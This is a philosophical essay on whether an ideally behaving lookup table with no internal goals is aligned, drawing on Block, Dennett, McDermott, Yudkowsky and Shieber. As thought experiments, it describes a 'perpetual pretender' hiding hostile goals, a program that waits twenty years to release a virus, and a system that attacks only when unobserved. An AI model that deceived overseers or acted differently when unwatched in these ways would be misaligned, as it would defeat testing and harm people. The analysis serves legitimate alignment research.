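Grace uses an example of two parked cars to argue against the view that preferences are only patterns in behavior. The couple in one car are enjoying sitting there, while the couple in the other are stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument. What is going on inside the cars is real, and it helps predict what will happen later.

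The cars behave alike only for a while, whereas the table and the reference agent respond alike for their whole lifetimes, so the example doesn't show that systems that would behave alike in every possible history can have different preferences. But Grace's reply treats preferences as internal parts that produce behavior. She adds that coherence arguments may not apply to a creature that has nothing like preferences "beyond a tendency to behave certain ways", which describes the table well. If a few of its entries amounted to buying the gym membership, nothing inside it would tend to correct them. Grace's account gives more content than Shah's formula does to the claim that an agent has goals, but it relies on internal preferences, which the table lacks.

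### Cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They test the MEG definition on odd variants of the mouse-and-cheese example. In one, there is no cheese, so every route is equally good and wandering at random looks the same as searching. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They argue that in each case the definition doesn't distinguish behavior that pursues the goal from behavior that doesn't.

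MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system's MEG is zero for any utility function it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this, but reply that if zero is the highest score available, every way of behaving is equally directed at the cheese. This is a weak objection, because a score of zero means only that the choices provide no evidence of the goal, which is the right result for the stone. The mouse might still want cheese when there isn't any, but MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that the goal is absent.

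A stronger objection concerns how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece or any piece. It might want to eat now or later, or just to stop feeling hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to choose between such descriptions. We could test a real mouse by offering mozzarella or delaying the meal, but we could never run every test. The complete table has an entry for every test that its inputs can represent, so in principle we can distinguish any two goals unless they lead to the same responses in every history, as the helpful agent's goal and the pretender's do.

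Looking inside didn't work any better in their experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its internal numbers. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can take too many internal forms for a classifier to recognize, but admit that this classifier may have been at fault. Running the networks on examples from both tasks would probably have shown which task each had learned, so the experiment is better evidence against one way of looking inside than against measuring goals by behavior.

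Rajcic and Søgaard mainly argue that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. A measurement then shows how well a system fits a particular model, not a property the system has by itself. Dennett also accepts rival interpretations, but he thinks how well each one predicts is an objective fact. The two positions are therefore closer than they sound. In the thought experiment, both make it hard to say that the reference agent has goals and the table doesn't, because any interpretation that predicts one machine's responses predicts the other's equally well.

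### What "a system with no goals" can mean

The thought experiment describes the table as having no goals, which is correct if "goals" means internal states that represent or favor some outcome and help cause the system's actions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls a system mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and a process for achieving that goal, and behaviorally goal-directed if attributing goals to it predicts its behavior better than other explanations do. The post conjectures that, under certain assumptions, behaviorally goal-directed systems will also be mechanistically goal-directed, but the aligned table would be only behaviorally goal-directed.

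The post compares this with a result from computer science. Some abstract machines may have several possible next steps at each point. We can convert any such machine into one that has only one next step and accepts exactly the same inputs, but the new machine works differently inside and is usually far larger. Similarly, the aligned table is an enormously larger equivalent of the reference agent.

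Changing the two systems would also show the difference between them. The paper *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system to find out whether it has mechanisms that store and stabilize information about goals or only appears to have goals. If the reference agent has a state that represents whose interests it should serve, an engineer could alter its responses in a huge number of situations by changing that state. The table has no such state, so the engineer would have to rewrite every affected entry.

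If "no goals" instead means that attributing a goal to the system wouldn't help anyone predict it, then a table filled in at random has no goals, but the aligned table does. By this criterion, which is Dennett's, the aligned table is trying to do what its user wants, so it meets Christiano's definition of alignment. Anyone who defines alignment by motives and still denies that the table is aligned therefore has to require internal goals. The pretender is a reason to require them, because its hostility wouldn't show in its response to any possible input.

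## The view that the alignment belongs to whoever filled the table

If the table's makers filled it by running the reference agent, then the agent considered the request to break into the neighbor's account and decided against it, and the makers stored "Refuse". The agent had an internal goal even if the table has none. This suggests a fourth answer to whether the table is aligned, which is that it passes on someone else's alignment, as a recording passes on a comedian's wit. People who laugh at the recording are right that somebody was funny, and they attribute the wit to the comedian.

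### A pun, two chess games and a radio

Block similarly credited the intelligence of his own machine to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. He rejected the objection that, by this reasoning, any machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. Engineers who built an intelligent machine, he argued, would presumably give it ways of learning and solving problems. The intelligence it then showed would be its own, just as a person's intelligence is her own even if her parents worked hard to produce it.

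The same distinction separates the reference agent from the table. Engineers may have spent years giving the agent good aims, but it uses those aims to choose responses that the engineers never considered. McDermott makes a related point about programs that play a game better than their programmers. When such a program finds a forced win, it has found something the programmer never saw. The table, by contrast, contains only responses that the agent had already worked out.

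In another of Block's examples, a man called Jones plays two of the world's best chess players at once. Using a method he read about in a comic book, he waits for the first grandmaster's opening move, plays it against the second, and carries the second's reply back to the first. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so Jones will win one game and lose the other, or draw both. Block concludes that a performance is misleading as a sign of intelligence to the degree that it merely echoes someone else's intelligence.

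Jones's method also fails if one of the grandmasters goes home, because he then has to choose his own moves. The aligned table's good conduct also came from elsewhere, but the table no longer needs its source, so a user need not worry that it will fail in the same way. It is like a Jones who owns a book containing a grandmaster's reply to every possible position. He may still understand nothing about chess, but he would be hard to beat.

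Block's third comparison is with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies as long as an intelligent person is at the other end. He calls both the radio and his machine conduits for intelligence, but sees a crucial difference. The person at the other end of the radio has to hear each question before answering it. Nobody hears the questions typed into the machine, because the programmers influence its replies only through what they stored beforehand. The machine therefore has a capacity to reply sensibly, which the radio lacks. Similarly, if someone destroyed the reference agent, a radio link to it would go silent, but the table would keep responding well for the rest of its century.

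This difference is a difficulty for the view that the table's alignment belongs only to whoever filled it. A bridge is strong because of an engineer's skill, but the strength belongs to the bridge, which would still stand if she forgot everything she knew. On Block's account, the capacity to respond well belongs to the table in the same way. So the view can be right only if alignment is more than that capacity, as it is on the motivational view. The view does explain why the table seems to care about its users, since an agent that did care chose every response.

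### Recording as slow transmission

McDermott thinks the table and the radio are more alike than Block allows. He cites Richard Purtill, who asked in 1971 where a computer's answers in a Turing test would come from. If a programmer had written them in advance, Purtill argued, the judge would only be comparing two sets of human answers, one of which arrived by computer. McDermott supports this with a series of cases:

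1. An actor playing Aunt Bertha answers the judge directly over a text line.
2. For each of the roughly 10³⁶⁷ remarks the judge might make next, a different actor records a reply. The judge makes one remark and receives the matching recording. The actors then prepare for the next remark.
3. With more actors, the team stays two remarks ahead of the judge, then three, and so on.
4. About 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ actors record replies for every possible conversation before the judge arrives.

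The first case is obviously cheating. In the second, McDermott writes, the recording is "just a transmission line with a delay". He sees no credible point at which the delay becomes too long for the judge to be communicating with the actors, so he concludes that the final table is a conduit too.

But Block's remark about the radio does supply a boundary, which is whether the people who prepare the replies learn what the judge has said. In the second and third cases, the actors do learn this and use it to prepare the next recordings. In the last case, they learn nothing about the actual conversation. Block applies the same test to a version of his machine whose programmers keep adding strings during the conversation. He says the machine still does the responding, because the programmers never see the judge's remarks. He contrasts this with a notorious "machine" of long ago in which a small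 man hid, listened to the questions and answered them.

The boundary can matter in practice. If the reference agent is still running and reads in a newspaper that a medicine is dangerous, a radio link to it will pass on the warning, but the table will warn its user only if the news also reaches the table.

### Yudkowsky's search for the source

In *GAZP vs. GLUT* ("Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle" vs. "Giant Lookup Table"), Yudkowsky gives a more general reason to consider where the table came from. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves exactly like a person but is not conscious. A body controlled by a lookup table of some person's responses seems to be an example, because it would talk about its inner life and even write papers on consciousness.

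Yudkowsky starts from a game that the physicist Richard Feynman played with his father, who would ask what made a toy go. They traced the toy's energy back from its spring to the boy who wound it, then to the food he ate and the sun that made the food grow. Yudkowsky proposes tracing improbability back in the same way. A table containing exactly the right responses is extremely unlikely to arise by chance, so something must explain how it came to exist. Even the small table, with two candidate responses for each of its 84 entries, would come out right by chance only about once in 2 × 10²⁵ attempts.

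He then imagines a philosopher offering one explanation after another:

1. **The makers computed the table from a description of a human brain.** In that case a conscious process produced the responses. The table is no more a zombie than a cellphone is, since a phone can talk about consciousness when there is a conscious caller on the line.
2. **A quantum device generated the table at random.** Yudkowsky assumes that such a device produces every possible result, each in a different branch of the universe. It therefore produces every possible table, and something still has to pick out the right one. If something picked it by design, that something was probably conscious.
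3. **Somebody drew the right table by pure chance, because the thought experiment says so.** Then the improbability comes from the philosopher who specified the example. When readers imagine what the table would say about its inner life, their own minds supply the words.

Yudkowsky concludes that if we trace talk about consciousness back to its source, we generally find consciousness, though it may be far from the speaker.

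### From consciousness to alignment

The post ends with a short application to "Friendly AI", an older name for AI that is good for people. Yudkowsky had met many people who thought that an arbitrarily generated powerful AI would turn out to be moral. He replies that if an AI does "improbably nice things", the explanation has to include how someone chose its design from a huge space of possibilities. This is advice about how to get a well-behaved AI, and he doesn't address here whether a well-behaved table is aligned.

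Another post, *Why didn't you tell him the truth?*, extends the principle from consciousness to intent. It begins with someone who says he kept quiet because he expected bad consequences, not out of fear. The other speaker asks what he thinks fear is. The post proposes that we should infer intent as a cause of optimized behavior, much as Yudkowsky infers consciousness as a cause of talk about experience.

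Neither post discusses the aligned table, but one could extend their reasoning to it as follows:

1. The table's responses are too good to be a coincidence, so something selected them.
2. Whatever selected them was selecting for responses that serve people well.
3. It must therefore have wanted to serve people well.
4. So the alignment is real, but it belongs to whatever selected the responses.

Step 3 doesn't follow. Suppose the makers fill the table by running the perpetual pretender, which gives the same responses as the reference agent but wants to wipe out humanity. The entries will be identical, but they will trace back to a hostile mind. Or suppose a team of scriptwriters fills the table for money and doesn't care whether it helps anyone. The responses will then trace back to people who knew what an aligned agent would do but didn't necessarily want it done. Conversely, if a security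 company writes the catastrophic table to test its virus detectors, murderous responses will trace back to people with good motives.

A defender of the borrowing view could say that the scriptwriters were copying an aligned agent they had imagined. But that agent's alignment would be imaginary too. Much the same is true of the thought experiment, which stipulates its reference agent. The table's good responses ultimately trace back to the person who describes the example and to the reader's own idea of good conduct.

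### Whether the agent's goals could survive in the table

McDermott doubts that everything in a table must come from minds outside it. His procedure for converting a model of a mind into a table starts with a program that models Aunt Bertha. The program repeatedly reads a remark, replies, and updates its store of beliefs. The procedure replaces this cycle with a separate branch for every possible remark, works out the reply and the new beliefs in each branch, and does the same for the next remark until the hour of conversation is used up. At the start, the program might store the fact that her husband's name is Herb. By the end, the answer "Herb" appears in a huge number of entries, and the program no longer needs the stored fact.

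McDermott asks when the program stops being intelligent as it is converted into a table, given that its abilities never change, and finds no plausible point. By the same reasoning, if the reference agent is a program and has goals, the aligned table would have them too, spread over its entries as Herb's name is. McDermott calls the conversion "perfectly mindless", so no team of actors is responsible for the result.

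The conversion is less mindless than that suggests, because filling in a branch requires working out what the model would say and believe after a given remark, which amounts to running the model. Yudkowsky notes that computing a table from a human brain would create vast numbers of people, some in extreme pain. If the model has a mind when it runs normally, it presumably also has one during the conversion. The procedure therefore fits the borrowing view better than McDermott's own, because the agent does its thinking in advance and the table stores the results.

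### Ben-Yami's criticism

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, so he sees no need to examine what produces its words. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, he cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside".

If behavior means a series of outputs, this criticism can't distinguish the aligned table from the reference agent, because any fault in the table's outputs would also be a fault in the agent's. But we often describe behavior by more than its outputs. An actor who shouts "Fire!" on stage makes the same sound as someone who has seen smoke, but he isn't warning anyone. Similarly, one could say the agent promises to keep a secret while the table only plays back the words of a promise. That would be a difference in linguistic behavior, though it seems to depend on where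 the words come from. The difference matters less for a table that acts as well as talks, because it would keep the secret.

### A table that nobody filled

The borrowing view is hardest to defend when a table comes together by accident, because then there is nobody for the alignment to belong to. Block would still judge his own machine unintelligent in this case, because he objects to its replies being "mere echoes", with only very simple processing behind them, rather than to their being echoes at all. The pun and the chess games therefore explain why his machine seems clever, but not why it is unintelligent. Yudkowsky also accepts that a table produced by pure chance wouldn't be conscious, since "there's got to be more to it than inputs and outputs".

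McDermott is more reluctant to dismiss such a machine. He points out that the possible tables include one that settles every mathematical conjecture of interest to humanity and one that composes symphonies in the style of Mozart, though nearly all print gibberish. But he thinks that if a table could pass the Turing test, we couldn't rule out that it was an optimized version of a genuine model of a mind.

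An accidental copy of the aligned table would be as safe to use as the original, because it has the same entries. Origin can still matter when nothing else differs. For example, a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery because the central bank didn't issue it. But to treat alignment the same way, people would have to care where the responses came from even when they knew every response.

In practice they wouldn't know all the responses, so the table's origin would be important evidence about the ones they hadn't seen. Suppose a tester tries 40 of the small table's 84 histories and gets a good response every time. If she is certain that somebody filled the table by tossing coins, each of the other 44 entries is still as likely to be bad as good, and the chance that they are all good is about one in 18 trillion. But suppose she started out thinking there was one chance in a million that the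 makers had used the reference agent, and that otherwise they had tossed coins. Coin tosses would give 40 good responses only about once in a trillion times, so the odds are now about a million to one that the makers used the agent, and she can expect the remaining responses to be good.

McDermott says humanity could inspect only a tiny fraction of a full-sized table's entries in the lifetime of the universe. Anyone who found such a table would need a guarantee of its contents, perhaps "signed by God".

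People raise a similar worry about language models, which learn much of their behavior by imitating humans. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, some critics call the models' human-like social behavior fake, brittle or unstable, and expect it to break down as the models become more powerful. The accidental table's kindness may be fake, since nobody is behind it, but it isn't brittle, because every entry is good.

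One might therefore call the accidental table neither aligned nor misaligned, just as a stone is neither honest nor dishonest. This is a third verdict only if "not aligned" means misaligned. If it means only lacking alignment, the table is not aligned. Definitions based on motives differ on this. A definition that compares two agents' preferences gives the table no score, while one that counts any AI not trying to help as misaligned rules out a third verdict.

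A drawback of allowing a third verdict is that an accidental copy of the catastrophic table would also be neither aligned nor misaligned. People would need other words for the difference between the two tables, perhaps calling one safe and the other dangerous.

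## Whether a machine that cannot be built can test a definition

All four answers are verdicts on a machine that nobody could build. Even a table for an hour of typed conversation would not fit in the observable universe, and the aligned table would have to last a century and handle far more than text. An engineer who needs a working definition of alignment could refuse to give a verdict, on the grounds that the definition doesn't have to cover the table, just as a definition of "ladder" doesn't have to cover a ladder a billion light-years long.

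Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction, because he was attacking a claim about a concept. Suppose someone defines a grandmother as a gray-haired woman whose children have children. The definition is wrong because a brown-haired woman could have a grandson, and it would still be wrong if every grandmother who ever lived had gray hair.

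A behaviorist could answer that the definition of intelligence is closer to a scientific hypothesis. Block doubted this because it is hard to imagine what evidence could support the definition. He also considered a weaker version, in which psychologists treat the definition as a background assumption and test it along with the theories that use it. But nobody had given a reason to expect such theories to do well, and he thought the record of behaviorist psychology suggested they would not.

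He adds that such an assumption would be a law of psychology, whereas his machine breaks at most the laws of physics. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, people might still think just as they do now. People could also live in a world with unlimited storage, where the definition would wrongly count the machine as intelligent.

Block also suggests that the machine might be possible in our universe. If matter is infinitely divisible, a space the size of a human head could hold any amount of information. He imagines creatures the size of electrons who write out the entries, and in return people destroy the creatures' enemies in a particle accelerator.

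### Dennett's amendment

Another response is to change the definition so that the machine no longer meets it. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. If a problem offers ten options at each step, looking one step further multiplies the work by ten, and looking ten steps further by ten billion. Dennett, who responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978, proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that averts this explosion. The lookup machine doesn't meet this definition, because its size multiplies with every further exchange.

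Block first responds that this concedes his main point. The new condition is about what happens inside the system, so two systems that give the same replies could differ in intelligence.

His second reply is that "averts" is ambiguous. It could mean postponing the explosion for long enough, or avoiding it altogether:

- **Postponing.** A cleverly reduced version of his machine might postpone the explosion long enough to pass a reasonable test. It could use Basic English and imitate someone who gets bored, misreads questions and complains about the length of the test. It could also combine a few stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. The amended definition might then count it as intelligent.
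- **Avoiding.** Human minds may rely on methods that would explode if a task went on for long enough, as many AI programs do. The amended definition might then count people as unintelligent.

McDermott gives a good reason to doubt the first half of this dilemma. Suppose the judge says his name is Pradeep and later asks the machine to recall it. A pure table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name, while a program that can store the name in a labeled slot needs only one. But the slot is an ordinary programming technique, and anyone who added enough such techniques to get through an hour's conversation would be doing serious AI research. McDermott thinks a few tricks would make no serious difference to a table this large. He counts 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn, even with the judge limited to 500 characters and mostly common words, while the observable universe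 has room for only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubes one Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ meters) on a side.

Block also calls the amendment ad hoc, because someone may find another counterexample that it doesn't exclude. His candidate is the computer that simulates every particle in a person's body. It solves the same equations over and over, so it might need no more equipment to run for a decade than for an hour, and could therefore meet the amended definition.

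The amendment does have a natural motive, however, since a limit on storage is a precise way to require that a system has not simply memorized its replies. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, describe a child who multiplies 771 by 81. She knows by heart that 7 times 8 is 56, but she works out the rest. With a hundred memorized products and a method, she can multiply numbers of any length. If she instead memorized every product of two numbers below 1,000, she would need a million entries and still could not multiply 1,000 by 1,001. They say that a program consisting only of such a table feels like cheating, because its stored answers already contain all the computation.

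### How long a table could keep talking

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block is right in principle, but argues that a real conversation can show that a system is not a lookup table. His argument has four steps:

1. The system replies sensibly in a random sample of conversations.
2. It would therefore, almost certainly, reply sensibly in a large share of all possible conversations, including those nobody has tried.
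3. A table that covered so many conversations would not fit in the universe.
4. The system is therefore not such a table.

The idea for the second step comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which someone who can't check a claim directly asks questions that only a truthful partner could reliably answer. Suppose Peter claims that two huge networks are different, and Victoria can't tell whether he's right. She secretly picks one, scrambles its layout and asks Peter which it was. If the networks differ and Peter has enough computing power, he will always answer correctly. If they have the same structure, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

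Shieber compares testing a general ability to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch. If three quarters of the darts land in the red, the patch probably covers much of the board. In his example, a system has the general ability if it replies sensibly to more than half of all possible series of remarks, and it passes the test if it does so in at least three quarters of *k* random trials. The chance that a system without the ability passes is less than e^(−*k*/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 trials and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

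His third step requires a limit on how much the universe can store. At one bit per cubic Planck length, the universe could hold fewer than 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. English carries about five bits per word, since context makes most letters easy to guess. A text of *n* bits can take 2ⁿ forms, and 2ⁿ reaches 10²⁰⁰ when *n* is about 670. A table would therefore run out of room after about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would be about 800 words, or four minutes.

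Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined these figures. At 200 words a minute, speech carries about 16.7 bits a second, so a machine that can store *N* bits can last at most

*t* = log₂ *N* / 16.7

seconds. Doubling the memory therefore adds only 0.06 seconds. A very large memory also has the problem that signals take time to cross it, and an entry is useless if it arrives after the test has ended. His calculations give these limits:

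| Memory | Longest test |
|---|---|
| Fills the universe, with one bit per cubic Planck length | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, in a universe ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
| The best size once signals have to travel there and back | 26.9 seconds |
| The best size if surface area also limits storage | 18.0 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimeter | 5.6 seconds |

A test that lasts only a few seconds, he remarks in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, "is no Turing Test at all".

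The limit based on surface area comes from the holographic principle, which grew out of work on quantum gravity. Under this principle, the information a region can hold depends on the area of its boundary, however finely matter divides. Shieber uses it to reject the suggestion about infinitely divisible matter, since the electron-sized scribes would run out of room too. The limit does not affect Block's main reply, because a world with different physics is still logically possible. Shieber concludes that "Block is right, yet Dennett may be too." He claims to have shown only that the lookup machine is no reason to doubt that whatever passes the test is intelligent.

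The same statistics are less reassuring about alignment. An AI that releases a virus in one history out of a billion is not aligned, even though someone who talks nonsense in one conversation out of a hundred can still be intelligent. To be 95% confident that bad responses were rarer than one in a billion, a tester would need about three billion random trials with no bad responses. She would also have to sample from all the histories that matter, including those in which an administrator leaves a password on the screen after twenty uneventful years.

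### What a small program would have to contain

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) applies computational complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed for a task grow with its size, to the Turing test. Aaronson assumes, generously, that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one concludes that the other is conscious. A table of every such exchange would be finite, so a computer could in principle pass the test by following it. A skeptic could still argue that any program that passed would need resources that grew exponentially with the length of the conversation, but Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for that.

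He then describes a reply to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a program could pass the test without understanding anything. Searle's critics said he was encouraging people to picture something like a giant lookup table. They agreed that a table wouldn't understand its answers, but thought this irrelevant because no such table could exist. To explain how a small, fast program passed, we would have to suppose that it had abstract concepts and could learn and reason.

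If the critics are right, a lookup table and an efficient program could give the same replies, but only the program would have a mind, because it is efficient. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position.

McDermott answers the objection that the table is too absurdly large to be an optimized mind. Programmers often make a program longer so that it runs faster, and nobody thinks this changes what the program is doing. Turning a mind into a table would be a ridiculous optimization in our universe, but it could make sense in a universe with unlimited storage, which is what people who use the table in an argument have chosen to imagine. However, unlimited storage doesn't settle whether the table would still be a mind.

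The critics' argument also applies to alignment, because a machine small enough to build couldn't store a separate answer for each history. To respond well to all of them, it would probably have to represent what people want. But the perpetual pretender would need the same knowledge to work out what the reference agent would do. So a well-behaved machine's small size is evidence that it understands what people want, but not that it shares those wishes.

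### A door handle at the speed of light

Ngo raised a related objection when Shimi argued that systems with the same behavior must be equally goal-directed. He said that two generally intelligent AIs that behaved identically, but whose thinking seemed to differ in how goal-directed it was, would be so far from anything people might experience that they shouldn't shape everyday concepts. In an analogy he admitted was somewhat strained, an engineer building a rocket uses the concept of length to check that the parts are the right size. Someone objects that the engine and a door handle would be the same length if both were moving at the speed of light, so the engineer needs a concept of length that still works at that speed.

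Shimi did not address the rocket in his answer. He suspected that he and Ngo meant different things by a system's insides, because he was thinking of source code or physical brain states. Ngo replied that he did mean what was inside the system, but described more abstractly. Shimi later conceded that the case for his position was far less settled than he had assumed.

The analogy is right about rockets. A ten-meter engine that passes an observer at eleven kilometers a second is shorter for that observer by about seven millionths of a millimeter, which engineers can ignore. But speeds close to that of light mattered to physicists who wanted to know what length is. Einstein's theory implies that an object's length depends on how the observer is moving relative to it, which nobody would have guessed from measuring everyday objects. An extreme case can therefore show that a general theory is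 wrong even if it is useless for building things.

Ngo was also talking about an infinite lookup table, whereas the aligned table is finite, and some complete tables are tiny. Suppose the table with 84 entries runs a machine that has four buttons and switches off after three turns. Someone could build it in an afternoon, and the dispositional and motivational views would disagree about it just as they do about the full table.

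Block could not have used such a small machine, because his opponents defined intelligence as the capacity to reply to whatever anyone might type, and no small table can do that. The objection from size is therefore weaker against the aligned table than against Block's. One could insist that only systems with wide abilities can be aligned, which would fit how most people in AI safety use the word. But that definition would exclude the small table because it can do so little, not because nobody could build it.

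### Analyzing a word and choosing a definition

Whether an impossible machine can serve as a counterexample depends on the purpose of the definition. A definition meant to capture what "aligned" means applies to every possible system, so a single clear counterexample refutes it. Block argues in a note that if intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, then neither can exist without the other in any possible world, whatever its laws of nature. Similarly, if alignment is just a disposition to respond well, then a well-behaved table would be aligned in a world with unlimited storage.

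An engineer may only want a rule that sorts the systems she is likely to meet. A vending machine may recognize a coin by its weight, width and magnetism. A disk of some impossible metal could match a real coin in all three, but the owner can safely ignore it and worry about forgeries that people can make. An engineer can likewise choose a definition of alignment because it is easy to check, or because its mistakes do little harm, even if it classifies the full table strangely.

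She can't ignore every strange example, though. The catastrophic table is impossible to build only because of its size, and a small program could wait twenty years and release the same virus. The pretender might also fit in an ordinary computer. A real system probably wouldn't stay cautious in every possible situation, but one that attacked only when it was 99.9% sure that nobody was watching would be nearly as hard to detect.

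The dispositional view needs the analysis when it says that alignment consists only in what a system would do. Its defenders can't easily dismiss the table for being too large, at least if they follow Shimi, who wanted to define goal-directedness as if we had unlimited computing power and knew everything the system would do. But they don't need to, since they can accept that the table is aligned. They also have no reason to follow Dennett's amendment and limit storage, because a memorized refusal to rob someone protects the victim as well as any other refusal, even though a memorized answer may be a poor sign of intelligence.

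The motivational view also needs the analysis if it says that good goals are part of what alignment is. The pretender can show that hostile goals matter, but only a well-behaved system without goals can test whether good goals are required. Christiano's definition has the more practical use of picking out a research problem, and it can do that without deciding whether the lookup table is aligned.

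Interpretationism is a general claim about what having a goal is, so it has to cover the table. If Dennett added to his account of goals the condition he added to his account of intelligence, the table would no longer count as having goals, but the reference agent still would. He would then have to give up the idea that having a goal is just a matter of behaving in ways that attributing the goal predicts well. The borrowing view also needs the analysis, because it is a claim about whose alignment the table displays.

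The claim that goals help people predict what AI systems will do doesn't depend on a definition of "aligned". It is about systems that people can build, so the full table, which cannot be built, is not evidence against it, just as the impossible coin is not evidence that the vending machine works badly.

Engineers might find that every buildable system that always behaves well does so because it has good goals. A definition based on behavior and one based on goals would then sort all real systems identically, and engineers could use whichever was easier to check. According to his note, if intelligence and sensible replies always went together because some inner structure produced the replies, Block would identify intelligence with the structure, not with the replies. By the same reasoning, alignment would be the good goals, not the behavior they caused. A defender of the dispositional view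 could answer that we wouldn't say a steel bridge's strength is the bonds between its atoms, even though those bonds make every steel bridge strong.

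## Whether goals add anything once all behavior is fixed

An engineer who can't read a system's full policy has to predict its behavior from other evidence, and its goals may be some of the best evidence available. Goals then have an epistemic role, as evidence of how the system will behave. They would also have a constitutive role if having the right goals were part of being aligned. The lookup table seems useful for separating these roles, because anyone who has all its entries needs no further evidence about its behavior.

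### A probe that is right nine times in ten

The epistemic claim is clearest as a claim about probability, which is also how Grace defended coherence arguments. Let *π* be a system's full policy, *D* a sample of its behavior, *G* its goals and *r*ₕ its response to history *h*. The claim has two parts:

- P(*r*ₕ | *π*, *G*) = P(*r*ₕ | *π*) for every history *h*.
- P(*r*ₕ | *D*, *G*) ≠ P(*r*ₕ | *D*) for at least some histories outside the sample.

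Someone who knows a system's full policy can't improve any prediction by learning its goals, but someone who has seen only a sample of its behavior often can.

Suppose a machine has the same four buttons as the table with 84 entries, but nobody knows how it works. A tester tries all 20 histories of one or two turns and gets a good response every time. She thinks the machine is either a helper, which always refuses to break into the bank account, or a thief, which refuses on the first two turns but transfers the money if the request comes on the third. Before the tests, she thought the two possibilities were equally likely. Both would have given the same 20 responses, so the odds are still 50:50.

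She then uses a probe that inspects the machine's internal states. It reads "helper" for 90% of helpers and 10% of thieves. If she gets that reading, the odds become 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 90:10. Finally, she gets the complete policy, which shows a refusal on the third turn.

| What the tester has | Chance of a refusal on the third turn |
|---|---|
| 20 good responses | 50% |
| 20 good responses and the reading "helper" | 90% |
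| 20 good responses and the reading "thief" | 10% |
| The complete policy and either reading | 100% |

If she had also considered the perpetual pretender, she could not have told from the complete policy whether the machine was a helper or a pretender. The probe might still have helped her decide, but it would not have changed any prediction about the machine's responses.

The probe's accuracy has to be judged against a separate standard. Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, so it may be unclear what a correct reading of a goal would be. For the tester's purposes, though, the probe's makers could score its readings against what machines then did on the third turn.

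Random choices complicate the claim about the full policy. An agent might toss a coin on Monday to decide whether to buy tea or coffee on Friday, without revealing the result. Its policy gives each drink a probability of 50%, but someone who could read its decision would know which one it would buy. The aligned table avoids this problem because it receives its random numbers as inputs, so its policy determines every output.

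In the example, the tester would have learned more from one more test than she did from the probe. A probe is most useful when she doesn't know which history to try, or can't safely try it, as with a chance to steal a password after twenty uneventful years. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi mentions another source of evidence, namely what a system could justifiably believe given its training data and how it learns.

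People might also attribute goals to a system only because they lack a better way to predict it. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah notes that someone who can name the weekday of any date seems very clever until he explains his method. Similarly, people credited the complexity of living things to a designer before they understood natural selection. If talk of an AI's goals is like this, it should become less useful as people learn to predict the AI in more detail. But the reference agent's goal is a state inside it that helps produce its responses, and that state would still exist after someone had read the full policy.

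The claim about the full policy also tells us less about goals than it seems to, because it is equally true of everything else about the machine. Once the tester knows every response, she can't improve her predictions by learning the maker's name or the color of the case. And a fact can be useless for prediction but still be part of what something is. If we knew how a doctor would treat every possible patient, learning that she had a medical license would not change our predictions about her treatments, but she would still need the license to be a licensed doctor. Goals could likewise be part of alignment even if they added nothing to a complete list of responses. Ruling this out requires assuming the dispositional view, that alignment concerns only responses.

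### What each verdict would prove

If the table is aligned, a system can be aligned without internal goals, but goals may still be part of what makes other systems aligned. A woman can become a mother by adopting a child, but if she gave birth to the child, that is part of what makes her its mother. In the same way, a table might be aligned because of its responses alone, while an agent might be aligned partly because of its goals.

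Anyone who takes this position should explain what the table and the agent have in common. One answer is that both behave ideally and lack hostile goals. This is the definition that excluded the perpetual pretender but not the table. Goals would then be part of what makes a system aligned, but only in the sense that it must not have hostile ones.

If the table is not aligned, then ideal behavior is not sufficient for alignment. Block drew the same kind of conclusion about intelligence. This leaves open what else alignment requires, because the table has no goals, but it also doesn't reason or understand anything, and its responses come from another system. People can agree that the table isn't aligned and disagree about why, just as Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts Block's verdict about intelligence but not his reason for it.

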